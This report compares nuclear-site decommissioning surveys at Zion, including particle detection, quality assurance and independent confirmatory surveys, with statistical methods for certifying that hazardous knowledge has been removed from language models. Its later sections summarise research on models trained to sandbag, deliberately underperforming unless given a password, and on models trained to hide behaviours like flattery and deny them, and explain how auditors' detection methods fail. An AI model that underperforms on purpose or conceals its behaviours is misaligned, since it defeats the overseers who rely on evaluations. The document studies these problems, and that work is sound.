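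### Discrete particles at Zion

The two reactors at the Zion Nuclear Power Station, on Lake Michigan about 40 miles north of Chicago, shut down in 1996 and 1997. In 2010 a specialist company, ZionSolutions, took over the station's license in order to dismantle them. Nobody has accused the company of faking data, but it had trouble with discrete radioactive particles, which the American Nuclear Society says escaped from the containment buildings and the fuel handling building during the dismantling.

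The usual tests, the Sign test and the rule about the average, would give no warning of a single radioactive particle in the soil. Draft guidance for the NRC by Chapman and colleagues cites a typical activity of 22,000 becquerels for cobalt-60 particles from reactors of Zion's type. The top 15 centimeters of soil in a survey unit of 2,000 square meters weigh about 480,000 kilograms, so one such particle raises the unit's average by less than 0.05 becquerels per kilogram. If a crew takes 29 soil cores, each 10 centimeters across, the chance that one contains the particle is about one in 9,000.

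Scanning is the remaining way to find discrete radioactive particles. Watson, Barr and Chapman (2024), in *NRC Perspectives on Discrete Radioactive Particles*, advise holding the detector closer to the ground and moving it more slowly, and note that particles are harder to detect once they are in soil or vegetation. Fragments of reactor fuel present another difficulty because their activity varies widely. Chapman and colleagues give an average of 15,000 becquerels but a geometric mean of 3,000. On the skewed (lognormal) distribution they describe, half the fragments are below 3,000 becquerels, and a scan that finds only those above the average would miss about four in five. The missed fragments would be the less dangerous ones, but in a later presentation Chapman and colleagues listed a comment on the draft that some very small particles may be too weak to detect and still pose a significant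 risk.

The NRC had warning of the problem at Zion. According to an NRC inspection report, its inspectors were already checking in 2013 what the company had done about an earlier violation over particle control. In September 2018, the agency approved the company's license termination plan, which included the survey methods.

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE), which surveys sites independently for the NRC, visited Zion in December 2019 and January 2020. Engel (2020), in *Independent Confirmatory Survey Summary and Results for the Remaining Land Areas*, reported that surveyors walking the site with gamma detectors marked seven places with readings above background. One contained a piece of concrete-like debris and another a discrete particle. A third, near the spent fuel storage area, had widespread high readings because of the fuel. ORISE took 37 soil and sediment samples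 and found nothing in its data that would prevent the site from meeting the criterion, with the caveat that it did not know what the company had found at two of the seven places.

In June 2020 ZionSolutions asked the NRC to release about 112 acres. NRC staff and contractors made a narrow survey for particles in April 2021, and the NRC decided it needed more information, partly because of the results. For a further round of scanning by hand, NRC staff had to take sensitivity figures from an ORISE report because the company had not supplied any. For each area, the planners asked whether ZionSolutions had already scanned nearly all of it by hand and, if not, whether there were other good reasons to think it free of particles. The NRC released most of the site on November 8, 2023, but kept about 5 acres of spent fuel storage under license (NRC, 2023).

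At Zion, the independent survey helped more than the statistics did. Random soil samples will almost never contain a particle, whoever takes them. ORISE's surveyors found one because they walked the ground with detectors and stopped where the readings rose, and the NRC could then insist on a slower search. The result can't be given an error rate like the one for a Sign test, because nobody knows how many particles escaped.

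The draft guidance focuses mainly on keeping particles inside the buildings. Chapman and colleagues want a licensee to isolate each survey unit once it has passed, keep even clean equipment off it and survey it again if anyone disturbs the ground. If a crew finds a particle during the final status survey, the licensee should check whether the scan could detect 10 to 50 percent of the activity that would matter for dose. If not, the licensee should redesign and repeat the survey. Several such finds could lead the NRC to question the licensee's earlier surveys.

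### Contamination below the surface

At Zion, demolition crews left basement walls and floors in the ground and covered them with fill. A detector at the surface is almost useless for checking them, because about 30 centimeters of soil absorbs or scatters 97 percent of the gamma rays from cesium-137, and only a few in a million get through a meter undisturbed.

Without scanning, a crew has to rely on boreholes. If the 20-square-meter patch in the earlier hot-spot example were round and lay three meters down, the crew would need about 120 boreholes on a triangular grid, instead of 29 samples, to be sure of hitting it in a 2,000-square-meter field. A narrow patch along a pipe would take more.

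The NRC's interim guidance avoids much of this problem by having crews survey excavations and basements before anyone fills them in. The agency published a draft in October 2023 and the final version in September 2024. According to the NRC, the guidance also covers materials the licensee plans to reuse, such as soil for filling a hole, and helps licensees model the dose from basements below the water table and from already contaminated groundwater.

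Soil that nobody has dug up remains hard to survey. In August 2025 the NRC issued a draft report that updates a 2012 method for extending MARSSIM's principles underground. Work on such surveys relies on geostatistics, which estimates the concentration between boreholes from their readings and from how quickly readings change with distance. An analyst can then make good use of each new borehole by drilling where the estimate is most uncertain, but a small leak between two boreholes may leave no sign in either. In December 2024 the Nuclear Energy Institute complained to the NRC about gaps in its guidance, including gaps on subsurface soils and radionuclides that are hard to detect.

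### Honest mistakes

A badly calibrated detector can do almost as much damage as a dishonest crew. Suppose the limit for a field is 250 becquerels per kilogram, the true average is 300 and the standard deviation is 100. With 29 correct readings, the field has practically no chance of passing the Sign test. If the detector reads 30 percent low, the readings average 210 and the chance of passing is about 70 percent. Doubling the number of readings raises that chance to about 96 percent, because more readings reduce the random error but not the calibration error.

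An unsuitable reference area or a class that is too low can have the same effect, but the licensee can correct the class itself. At Zion, the company turned an area of open land that had been in Class 3 into four Class 1 units. ORISE also checks classification separately, and Engel found that its data supported the classes of the units it visited.

In November 2024 the Navy detected plutonium-239 above the site's action level in an air filter from one of the parcels at Hunters Point. EPA's radiation laboratory reviewed the data and concluded that the detection was very likely a laboratory error (EPA, 2026). People caught the apparent error because the result was alarming enough to examine. If the laboratory had instead missed real plutonium, the filter would have looked like all the others and probably nobody would have examined it again, so routine checks are most valuable for results that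 look fine.

### Quality assurance

Before a survey, the licensee writes a quality assurance plan, whose checks each catch only some failures. The plan sets out how crews will calibrate instruments, collect and label samples, and record each time a sample changes hands. It also covers how often they will repeat measurements and what they will do when two results disagree.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
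|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurements by the same crew | Random scatter | A detector that always reads low |
| A source or sample of known activity | Poor calibration | Soil from the wrong place |
| Split samples | An error by one laboratory | Soil from the wrong place |
| Chain of custody | Swapping or loss after collection | A crew that fills the bag in the wrong place |
| Independent survey | Any of these errors, where it leads to a wrong result | Problems in units that nobody revisits |

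For a split sample, a technician mixes the soil thoroughly, divides it and sends the portions to two laboratories. Suppose the licensee's laboratory reports 210 becquerels per kilogram with an uncertainty of 15, and the regulator's reports 270 with an uncertainty of 20. The difference is 60, and its uncertainty is √(15² + 20²), or 25. If both laboratories were working properly, a difference this large would occur less than 2 percent of the time, so it should be investigated.

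Comparing results from two laboratories would not have exposed the fraud at Hunters Point, because the soil came from a clean pile and both laboratories would have reported the same result. Someone had to watch the crew dig to catch it. The U.S. Navy later hired another contractor to monitor how crews collect and document all future samples. The monitor's independence matters as much as its presence, since the original contractor also had supervisors on the site and two of them went to prison.

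Reviewing the plan before anyone collects data costs less than repeating a survey. The NRC, drawing on its reviews of past plans, encourages licensees to consult its staff early and often, while they are still deciding what the plan will cover. At that stage a reviewer can question a reference area, a survey unit's class or a scan sensitivity. The review came rather late for particles at Zion, where the NRC approved the plan in September 2018 and the company had finished most of the dismantling by 2019. Watson and colleagues now advise licensees to cover particles in the plan.

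Reviewers also look for gaps in the finished reports. In March 2019 the NRC responded to the first of ZionSolutions' final survey reports, and the company had to supply more information and submit a revised version that June.

### Independent confirmatory surveys

The strongest check is for someone else to measure the site again. The NRC does this through ORISE, which is funded through a Department of Energy contract and gains nothing if a site passes. ORISE reports its results to NRC staff, who decide how to respond.

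At Zion, Engel set out two questions in advance: whether ORISE's results agreed with the licensee's and were below the limits, and whether they supported the class of each unit. ORISE compared the soil results in one unit with a quantile plot, which matches the lowest readings in one set with the lowest in the other, and so on up to the highest. If both crews sampled the same soil properly, the points fall close to a straight line. If the licensee's set had too few high readings, the line would bend at one end, even if the two averages were similar.

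ORISE used ranked set sampling in two of the three units it sampled this way. The method suits a confirmatory survey because the surveyors are scanning anyway and can afford only a few laboratory samples, although the EPA Science Advisory Board doubted that surveyors would often find it useful.

Its coverage is thin, however. ORISE spent eight days at Zion and visited all or part of 22 survey areas, but took only 30 random soil samples. A spot check of this size is likely to catch widespread problems but also likely to miss rare ones. If 93 percent of a site's units were bad, as EPA's review suggested for the city's parcels at Hunters Point, a team rechecking three random units would almost certainly pick at least one bad unit. If only 5 percent were bad, the chance would be 14 percent, and the team would have to recheck 59 units on a large site to raise it to 95 percent.

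Even if a check resamples a unit with falsified data, it may not expose the falsification. The new results will differ from the reported ones only if the ground is contaminated or its natural radioactivity differs from that of the substituted soil. On clean land with similar natural radioactivity, the new results would agree with the old ones and make a dishonest crew seem reliable.

The NRC does not appear to publish a count of how often ORISE's results disagree with a licensee's. Without one, nobody outside the agency can judge how far to trust the many units that no one rechecks. The nearest substitute is the disagreement between the Navy and EPA at Hunters Point, but that site is a poor guide to others because the reviewers already suspected fraud. Regulators can get more from a small number of checks by keeping the choice of units secret until the licensee has submitted its data, because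 a crew that knows which units ORISE will visit needs to be careful only in those units.

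## Setting a limit and a test for residual knowledge in a model

A regulator that wanted to certify knowledge removal the way the NRC releases a site would need a limit, a background level, survey units and a statistical test. Nobody appears to have published such a procedure for AI models. The closest proposal is in *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that proposes requiring AI developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety and suggests borrowing risk limits from nuclear safety. However, it deals with permission to develop powerful systems, not the removal of particular knowledge. Applying the steps of a site survey to a model is therefore an inference from two separate fields.

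### How developers remove knowledge

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text and stores what it learns in billions of numbers called weights. Facts about a virus are spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so a developer cannot simply find those facts and delete them. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge.

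Exact unlearning means retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data, which is impractical for large models (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*). Approximate unlearning means adjusting the existing weights, which takes less computation but doesn't guarantee removal. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) sorts methods by whether they mainly change the data, the weights or the model's structure.

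Most methods that change the weights run ordinary training partly in reverse. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction error. To unlearn, a developer increases the error on a forget set, the material to remove, while keeping it low on a retain set, material the model should still know. One common method minimizes

error on the retain set − error on the forget set

The two sets are hard to separate. When Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested four such methods in *TOFU*, some models began producing gibberish after only two passes through the data.

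Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, changed the models' structure instead. They worked with models that contain many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process each word. They added new experts, trained the hazardous knowledge into them and then deleted them. On WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology that could be relevant to weapons, one model's score fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent after the deletion and a light cleanup.

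Data filtering keeps the knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strictest version of their filter removed every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8 percent of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training, but it cannot help with a model that is already trained.

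### Why a regulator might want proof

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and block some requests. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing weights therefore resembles unrestricted release of a site.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, treats such checks as the basis for holding developers accountable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unlearning as a commitment countries could make to each other, but judges current techniques insufficient.

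*Machine Unlearning in 2024* is less strict about unlearning for safety. It distinguishes removal required by law from corrections a developer wants to make, and argues that corrections can be useful without a formal guarantee. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that its developer can withdraw, but much less so for published weights.

The table sets out how the parts of a site survey could carry over.

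| At a nuclear site | In a model |
|---|---|
| Dose to a future resident | Extra harm the model makes possible |
| Concentration in soil | Score on a test of hazardous knowledge |
| Wide-area limit | Highest acceptable score in a subdomain |
| Reference area | Similar model that never trained on the material |
| Survey unit | Subdomain scored separately |
| Hot spot | Single dangerous item the model can still supply |
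| Minimum detectable concentration | Least knowledge the test would reliably reveal |

### From a test score to harm

The NRC describes MARSSIM as a way to show that a site meets established criteria. AI regulators have no established criterion for hazardous knowledge, so they would first have to decide how much extra harm is acceptable. They could define that harm as an increase in the chance that a novice succeeds in making a dangerous virus. They would then have to work out which test score corresponds to the acceptable increase.

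Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to measure the potential for harm directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory working on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

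Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The upper end of the interval is 11 times the lower end, whereas the uncertain dose model in the earlier example was off by a factor of two.

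The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

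Models of that generation had already outscored experts on written biology tests, but their high scores did not translate into a clear advantage in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize wrong answers or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. The models are more than a year old, and current ones may help more.

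The answer changes if people can do the harmful task at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems that required no laboratory work. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Choosing between the two studies is like a licensee choosing whether to base a concentration limit on a resident or an office worker. A regulator worried about laboratory novices would allow a higher test score than one worried about people who already have laboratory skills and need help with planning.

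Even a precise trial would give only one point on the curve relating scores to harm. A regulator would need several points, from models with different amounts of knowledge. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6 to 13.2 percent needs about 350 people in each of two groups. Repeating it for five models would take about 3,500 people.

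Until somebody does this, a regulator could be cautious and require a score close to that of an ignorant model. Developers already reason in a similar way about safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Testing had not shown definitively that the model had reached the relevant danger threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. As in Scenario A, inconclusive evidence counted against the model, but here the developer both set the rule and judged the result.

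### What an ignorant model scores

If the limit is "close to ignorant", the regulator needs a background level. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25 percent, but a model can do better without knowing any biology, because the answers contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives 46 percent. They also showed three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

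A better background is the score of a model that never trained on the material. The table compares O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model with their filtered ones. For the last row, they checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without ever showing it the options together.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| All four-option questions | 53% | 40–41% |
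| The 868 that are hard to guess from the options | 43% | 34–37% |
| 1,076 with each answer scored separately | 36% | 24–27% |

On the 868 harder questions, a limit of 35 percent would be about what an ignorant model scores. A limit ten points above that, around 45 percent, would be higher than even the unfiltered model's score. A score limit therefore means little until somebody has measured both an ignorant and an informed model on the same questions. These models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached about 50 percent on the full test. A larger model leaves more room to set a limit. The one Jin and colleagues used started at 83.2 percent.

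The reference model can give a false baseline in the same ways as a reference area. In tests, the word list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. If hazardous text gets past the filter, the reference model scores too high, and a contaminated model looks clean by comparison. If the filter removes too much ordinary biology, the reference model scores too low, and a properly cleaned model may fail.

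Chance differences between training runs matter too. In experiments on image classifiers, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 3 to 4 percentage points between repeated runs. A careful regulator would therefore want several reference models, just as surveyors sometimes use several reference areas. But a developer has to train each reference model from scratch, whereas a surveyor can find another clean field nearby. For a leading model, each one would cost about as much as the original, so regulators would probably have to rely on smaller reference models and argue that the background level measured in them applies to the full-size model.

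### What existing evaluations presume

The next choice is the null hypothesis. In January 2024, Maini and colleagues published the TOFU benchmark, which has strongly influenced how researchers test unlearning. They had a language model invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained other models on these facts. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they trained a reference model only on the remaining authors.

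Each question about a forgotten author is scored by a ratio, the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded right answer. A low ratio suggests that the model still knows the answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model and the reference model using D, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 60 percent of one model's ratios fall below some value and 40 percent of the other's do, the gap at that value is 0.2.

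The null hypothesis is that the two models' ratios have the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality" and treat a high value as strong forgetting. This approach presumes the model is clean, as in Scenario B, but has no discrimination limit or power check.

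*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation that makes the consequence easy to see. With n questions about the forgotten authors,

p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

Suppose the gap between the models is 0.2. With 40 questions, the number for two authors, p is about 0.40, which looks like good forgetting. With 400 questions, the number for 20 authors, the same gap gives a p of about 0.0000002, which looks like complete failure.

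Maini and colleagues did not exploit this weakness. None of their four methods reached even 0.05 with 40 questions, because the gaps were too large. The problem is more serious for a better method, or for a developer who can choose the number of questions. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), for example, still uses the p-value as a score.

A very powerful test has the opposite problem. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that two models retrained without the forget set, but with different training settings, will differ slightly. A sensitive test will detect this difference and reject the null hypothesis, even though neither model has any knowledge of the removed data. The paper proposes comparing the unlearned model's distance from a retrained model with its distance from the original model. But the null hypothesis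 is still that unlearning was effective, so too little data still makes a pass more likely.

Both problems arise because the null hypothesis is an exact match, with no gray region. An equivalence test adds one. The researcher sets a margin in advance, and the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least that large. *Gradient Concentration* uses such a test to compare unlearning methods, with a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction. To conclude that two methods are equivalent, the researcher must reject both the possibility that the first is at least 5 points higher and the possibility that it is at least 5 points lower. With too little data, the researcher can reject neither possibility.

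*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to abilities that a model should keep after unlearning. With a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, every comparison failed, including one where the average fell from 0.98 to 0.79, outside the margin, and one where it fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, within it. Failing the test leaves equivalence unproven, but the paper treats it as a rejection of equivalence.

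*K-Bench* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that unlearning changed nothing. It registers its tests in advance and compares treated and untreated models on 600 pairs of answers, with a calculated chance of more than 95 percent of detecting a 30 percent relative fall in leaks. This design removes the incentive to run a small test. But certification depends more on how much knowledge remains than on how much the model improved, and a model whose leak rate fell by 30 percent, from 80 to 56 percent, would still be far from clean.

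*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closest to Scenario A. It calculates an upper bound, at 99 percent confidence, on the probability that an image generator will still produce a removed concept under adversarial prompting. For violence in one generator, the bound was 73.7 percent before any unlearning. A regulator could release only models whose upper bound is below a limit. Fewer tests would then raise the bound and make a pass less likely. But the bound covers only the part of the model's internal space that a probe has linked to the concept, so it depends on the probe having found the right part.

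### A test with four-option questions

A regulator could build a Scenario A test from ordinary exam questions. Suppose an ignorant model answers 25 percent of them correctly, the limit is 35 percent, and alpha and beta are both 5 percent. The null hypothesis is that knowledge remains, meaning that the model would score at least 35 percent on the whole pool from which the auditor draws questions at random. The number of questions is

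n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the limit, p₁ is the ignorant model's score, and z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645. With p₀ = 0.35 and p₁ = 0.25, the formula gives about 225 questions, and the model passes if it answers 66 or fewer correctly. Lowering the limit to 0.30 halves the gray region and raises the number of questions to about 860.

These numbers are much higher than those for most soil surveys because a right-or-wrong answer gives so little information. The standard deviation of a single answer is about 45 percentage points, so a ten-point gray region gives a relative shift of about 0.2, whereas surveyors aim for more than 1.

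Now suppose the auditor reverses the null hypothesis to presume that the model is ignorant, and asks only 20 questions. The model fails only if it gets nine or more right, since an ignorant model would do that about 4 percent of the time. The table compares the two null hypotheses, with alpha at no more than 5 percent throughout.

| Questions | Null hypothesis | Ignorant model (25%) passes | Model at 35% passes |
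|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | Knowledge remains | 94% | 4% |
| 225 | Knowledge is gone | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | Knowledge remains | 23% | 4% |
| 20 | Knowledge is gone | 96% | 76% |

The auditor's choice of presumption hardly matters with 225 questions. With 20, a model at the limit passes about three times in four if the auditor presumes the knowledge is gone, and almost never if the auditor presumes it remains. Under the first presumption, as under Scenario B at a nuclear site, a developer who expects to fail gains by keeping the test short.

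Some current test sets are too small for this purpose. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) measures forgetting on 95 biology questions and 149 cybersecurity questions held out of the unlearning data. If answers were scored as right or wrong, the 95 biology questions could support a limit no lower than about 41 percent at the same error rates. *RepSelect* instead uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can reveal partial knowledge and may need fewer questions. A regulator could do the same, but would have to derive a new limit, because a probability of 35 percent does not mean the same as a score of 35 percent.

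The calculation also depends on the background. A filtered model like O'Brien and colleagues', which scores about 35 percent on the harder questions, would fail the 225-question test more than 95 percent of the time, even though it was never trained on the material. Raising the limit to 45 percent would fix this and require about 257 questions, but their unfiltered model, at about 43 percent, would then also be below the limit. The unfiltered model would still fail about five times in six, because passing requires a score of about 40 percent or less, but it would pass a longer test more often. It would be better to write questions that models cannot guess without the knowledge.

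### Scoring subdomains separately

A single score for all of biology can hide a model's knowledge of one dangerous topic, just as the average for a whole building can hide a contaminated room. WMDP-Bio has six topics, including dual-use virology and reverse genetics. Suppose a model scores 25 percent on five of them and 50 percent on the sixth. Its average is 29 percent. If the auditor spreads the 225 questions evenly over the topics, the model passes about 55 percent of the time. If the auditor asks all 225 questions on the sixth topic, the model almost always fails.

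Testing every topic this way takes 1,350 questions, but the harder part of WMDP-Bio has only 868. Splitting those evenly would give about 145 per topic, enough for a limit of about 38 percent. A model that lacks the knowledge would also have to pass all six tests, and if it passes each one 94 percent of the time and the results are independent, it has only a 69 percent chance of doing so. To reduce the risk of failing such a model, the developer would have to pay for more questions, as a licensee pays for more soil samples.

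A model's training data corresponds to a site's history. A developer can search the data for each topic and use the results to decide where to test most thoroughly. A regulator could adopt MARSSIM's safeguard and place every topic in the highest class until the developer produces evidence for a lower one.

Topics are harder to separate than areas on a floor plan. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that a model can assemble dangerous information from harmless facts, and that removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would go too far. A model may therefore show no knowledge of a topic when tested on it, yet still be able to work out the answers from neighboring topics. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) says that coverage is more than sample size. A thousand questions about one family of viruses would give a precise score for that family but reveal little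 about the others.

An auditor could respond by adding problems that require several steps and draw on several topics. These would test what a user can obtain from the model, but a wrong answer might reflect poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

### Single dangerous items

Some single items, such as one crucial step in a laboratory procedure, may be dangerous enough to matter on their own. A model can have a low average score and still supply one of them, so they need a separate check, like the search for hot spots at a nuclear site. The auditor asks for the item many times and counts how often the model supplies it.

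Language models normally choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers. Many evaluators instead always take the most likely word, so repeating a request 300 times gives the same answer each time and amounts to one measurement. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled random answers and found leaks from every leading unlearning method they tested.

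They also show how to calculate an upper bound on the leak rate. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95 percent upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 attempts produce no leak, the 95 percent upper limit on the leak rate is 0.0099, or about 1 percent. A model that leaked the item in 1 percent of attempts would get through all 300 without a leak about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result rules out rates much above 1 percent but not a rate of half a percent.

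A rate of 1 percent gives little protection against a persistent user. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 63 percent chance of producing the item at least once. *Leak@k* (2025) accounts for this by sampling several answers and scoring the one that leaks most. A regulator could start from the acceptable risk over many attempts and work backward to a limit. To keep the chance of a leak in 100 attempts below about 10 percent, the rate has to be below about 0.1 percent, and showing that takes roughly 3,000 attempts without a leak. This is feasible for a short list of items because automated queries cost much less than soil samples.

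Rarer leaks are harder to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers an evaluation in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, and compares harm rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. This result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly helps distinguish them. By the paper's formula, the evaluation would need about 6,000 prompts for a result with no harmful answers to be 20 times less likely under the higher rate.

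These bounds apply only to the kind of attempt the auditor made. Three hundred answers to one request bound the leak rate for that request, but a different wording may have a much higher rate. If the auditor draws 300 different requests at random from a large collection, the bound applies to the average leak rate over that collection. Neither bound covers a skilled user who searches for a wording that works.

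### Showing that the test could have found the knowledge

As with a radiation detector, a clean result is useful only if the test would have detected the knowledge if it were present. The auditor can check this by running the test on the original model, before unlearning. If that model also scores near the background, the questions are too hard or too poorly worded to reveal anything. The auditor could then test models with known, intermediate amounts of the relevant training to find the smallest amount that the test reliably detects, which would be the counterpart of the minimum detectable concentration.

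A model may also retain knowledge that its outputs do not reveal. Goel and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of unlearned models, and the classifiers could still recognize text from the forget set even when forget quality looked good. They define residual knowledge as the information about membership in the forget set that the original and unlearned models share, and suggest that a value near zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning.

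That suggestion goes too far, because the estimate is a lower bound. A high value shows that something remains, but a value near zero may only mean that the classifiers were too weak to find it. A model may also recognize a text without being able to supply the dangerous information in it, so a regulator would need another step to estimate harm from internal traces.

Still, internal measurements can catch a model that has only learned to give different answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that verification requires these measurements. It describes an audit that compares a model's internal activity on the removed material with its activity on material it should have kept. The comparison distinguishes real removal from general drift in the model, much as surveyors use a reference area to distinguish contamination from background. The audit rejected models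 whose outputs only imitated unlearning, but the paper leaves extending it to generative models for future work.

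## Where a model differs from a site

Before a survey starts, surveyors can calculate the minimum detectable concentration from the detector's calibration and the background radiation. An auditor of an AI model can't calculate an equivalent limit, because the audit's result depends on both what the model has retained and elicitation, the auditor's effort to bring it out. Nobody knows how much more a better effort would have found.

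### What an audit can miss

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a blind test of elicitation at the UK AI Security Institute with outside partners. One group prepared five language models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second group had to work out which models these were. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and examining internal activity, it had classified only one of the five models correctly, having missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

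Taylor and colleagues say that their sample is too small to give a detection rate. The first group was also trying to fool the second, so the test is closer to the case of a dishonest developer than to an honest removal that went wrong. For certification, the more useful result is that training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. One answer is far too little to teach a model a subject, so the models must already have had the ability.

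The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a higher score was weak evidence that a model had been hiding its ability. This matters less to a regulator, who wants to know how much a model can do and can use the higher score. But Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons, so even the higher score may be too low.

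Asking more questions does not make up for weak elicitation. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out the mathematics for a related problem, estimating what share of a test's questions a model saw during training. They define the efficacy of a detection method, e, as the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the scores on unseen ones. With m questions, a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, they get

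smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

With an efficacy of 0.5 and 400 questions, the smallest share of the test that an auditor could detect the model had seen is about 25 percent. Four times as many questions would halve that share, much as longer counting lowers a detector's limit. But if the model's answers to seen and unseen questions look the same, the efficacy is zero and no number of questions is enough. The same applies to an unlearned model whose answers give no sign of what it has retained.

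### Planting known knowledge as a calibration source

Surveyors calibrate a detector with a source of known activity. Auditors could similarly train known facts into a model and count how often a second team, which has not seen the facts, finds them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with hidden behaviors instead of hazardous knowledge. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. Using conversation alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. With the best tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of unfinished texts, it succeeded in 58.0 percent.

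The failures cluster, so the runs are not independent. If they were, four runs, each with a 58 percent chance of success, would find the habit 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.42⁴). With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their habit from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Success also depended on the habit. In conversation, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

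*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for planted secrets. In two of its three settings, auditors who wrote the first words of the model's answer had a very high success rate. In the third, based on the word game Taboo, every method was largely ineffective when auditors asked directly.

Calibration is still possible despite such differences. A detector is hundreds of times less sensitive to thorium-230 in soil than to radium-226, so surveyors state a separate limit for each. Auditors could likewise state a separate detection rate for each way of planting knowledge and rely on the lowest. But nobody knows which kind of planted knowledge best resembles what is left after unlearning, whereas surveyors usually know from the site's history which substance they are looking for. Sondej and colleagues avoid test sets that first train the target facts into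 a model, because removal may look more durable for inserted knowledge than for knowledge from the original training.

An auditor could also try to calibrate the detector on the audited model. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), the auditor instructs the model to act on each suspected intention and uses its answers as labeled examples. On these examples, the detector's raw score overstated the evidence about threefold, and the corrected score slightly understated it. The paper calls this a best case, since a model with a trained-in objective may not behave like one that has been instructed to pursue it.

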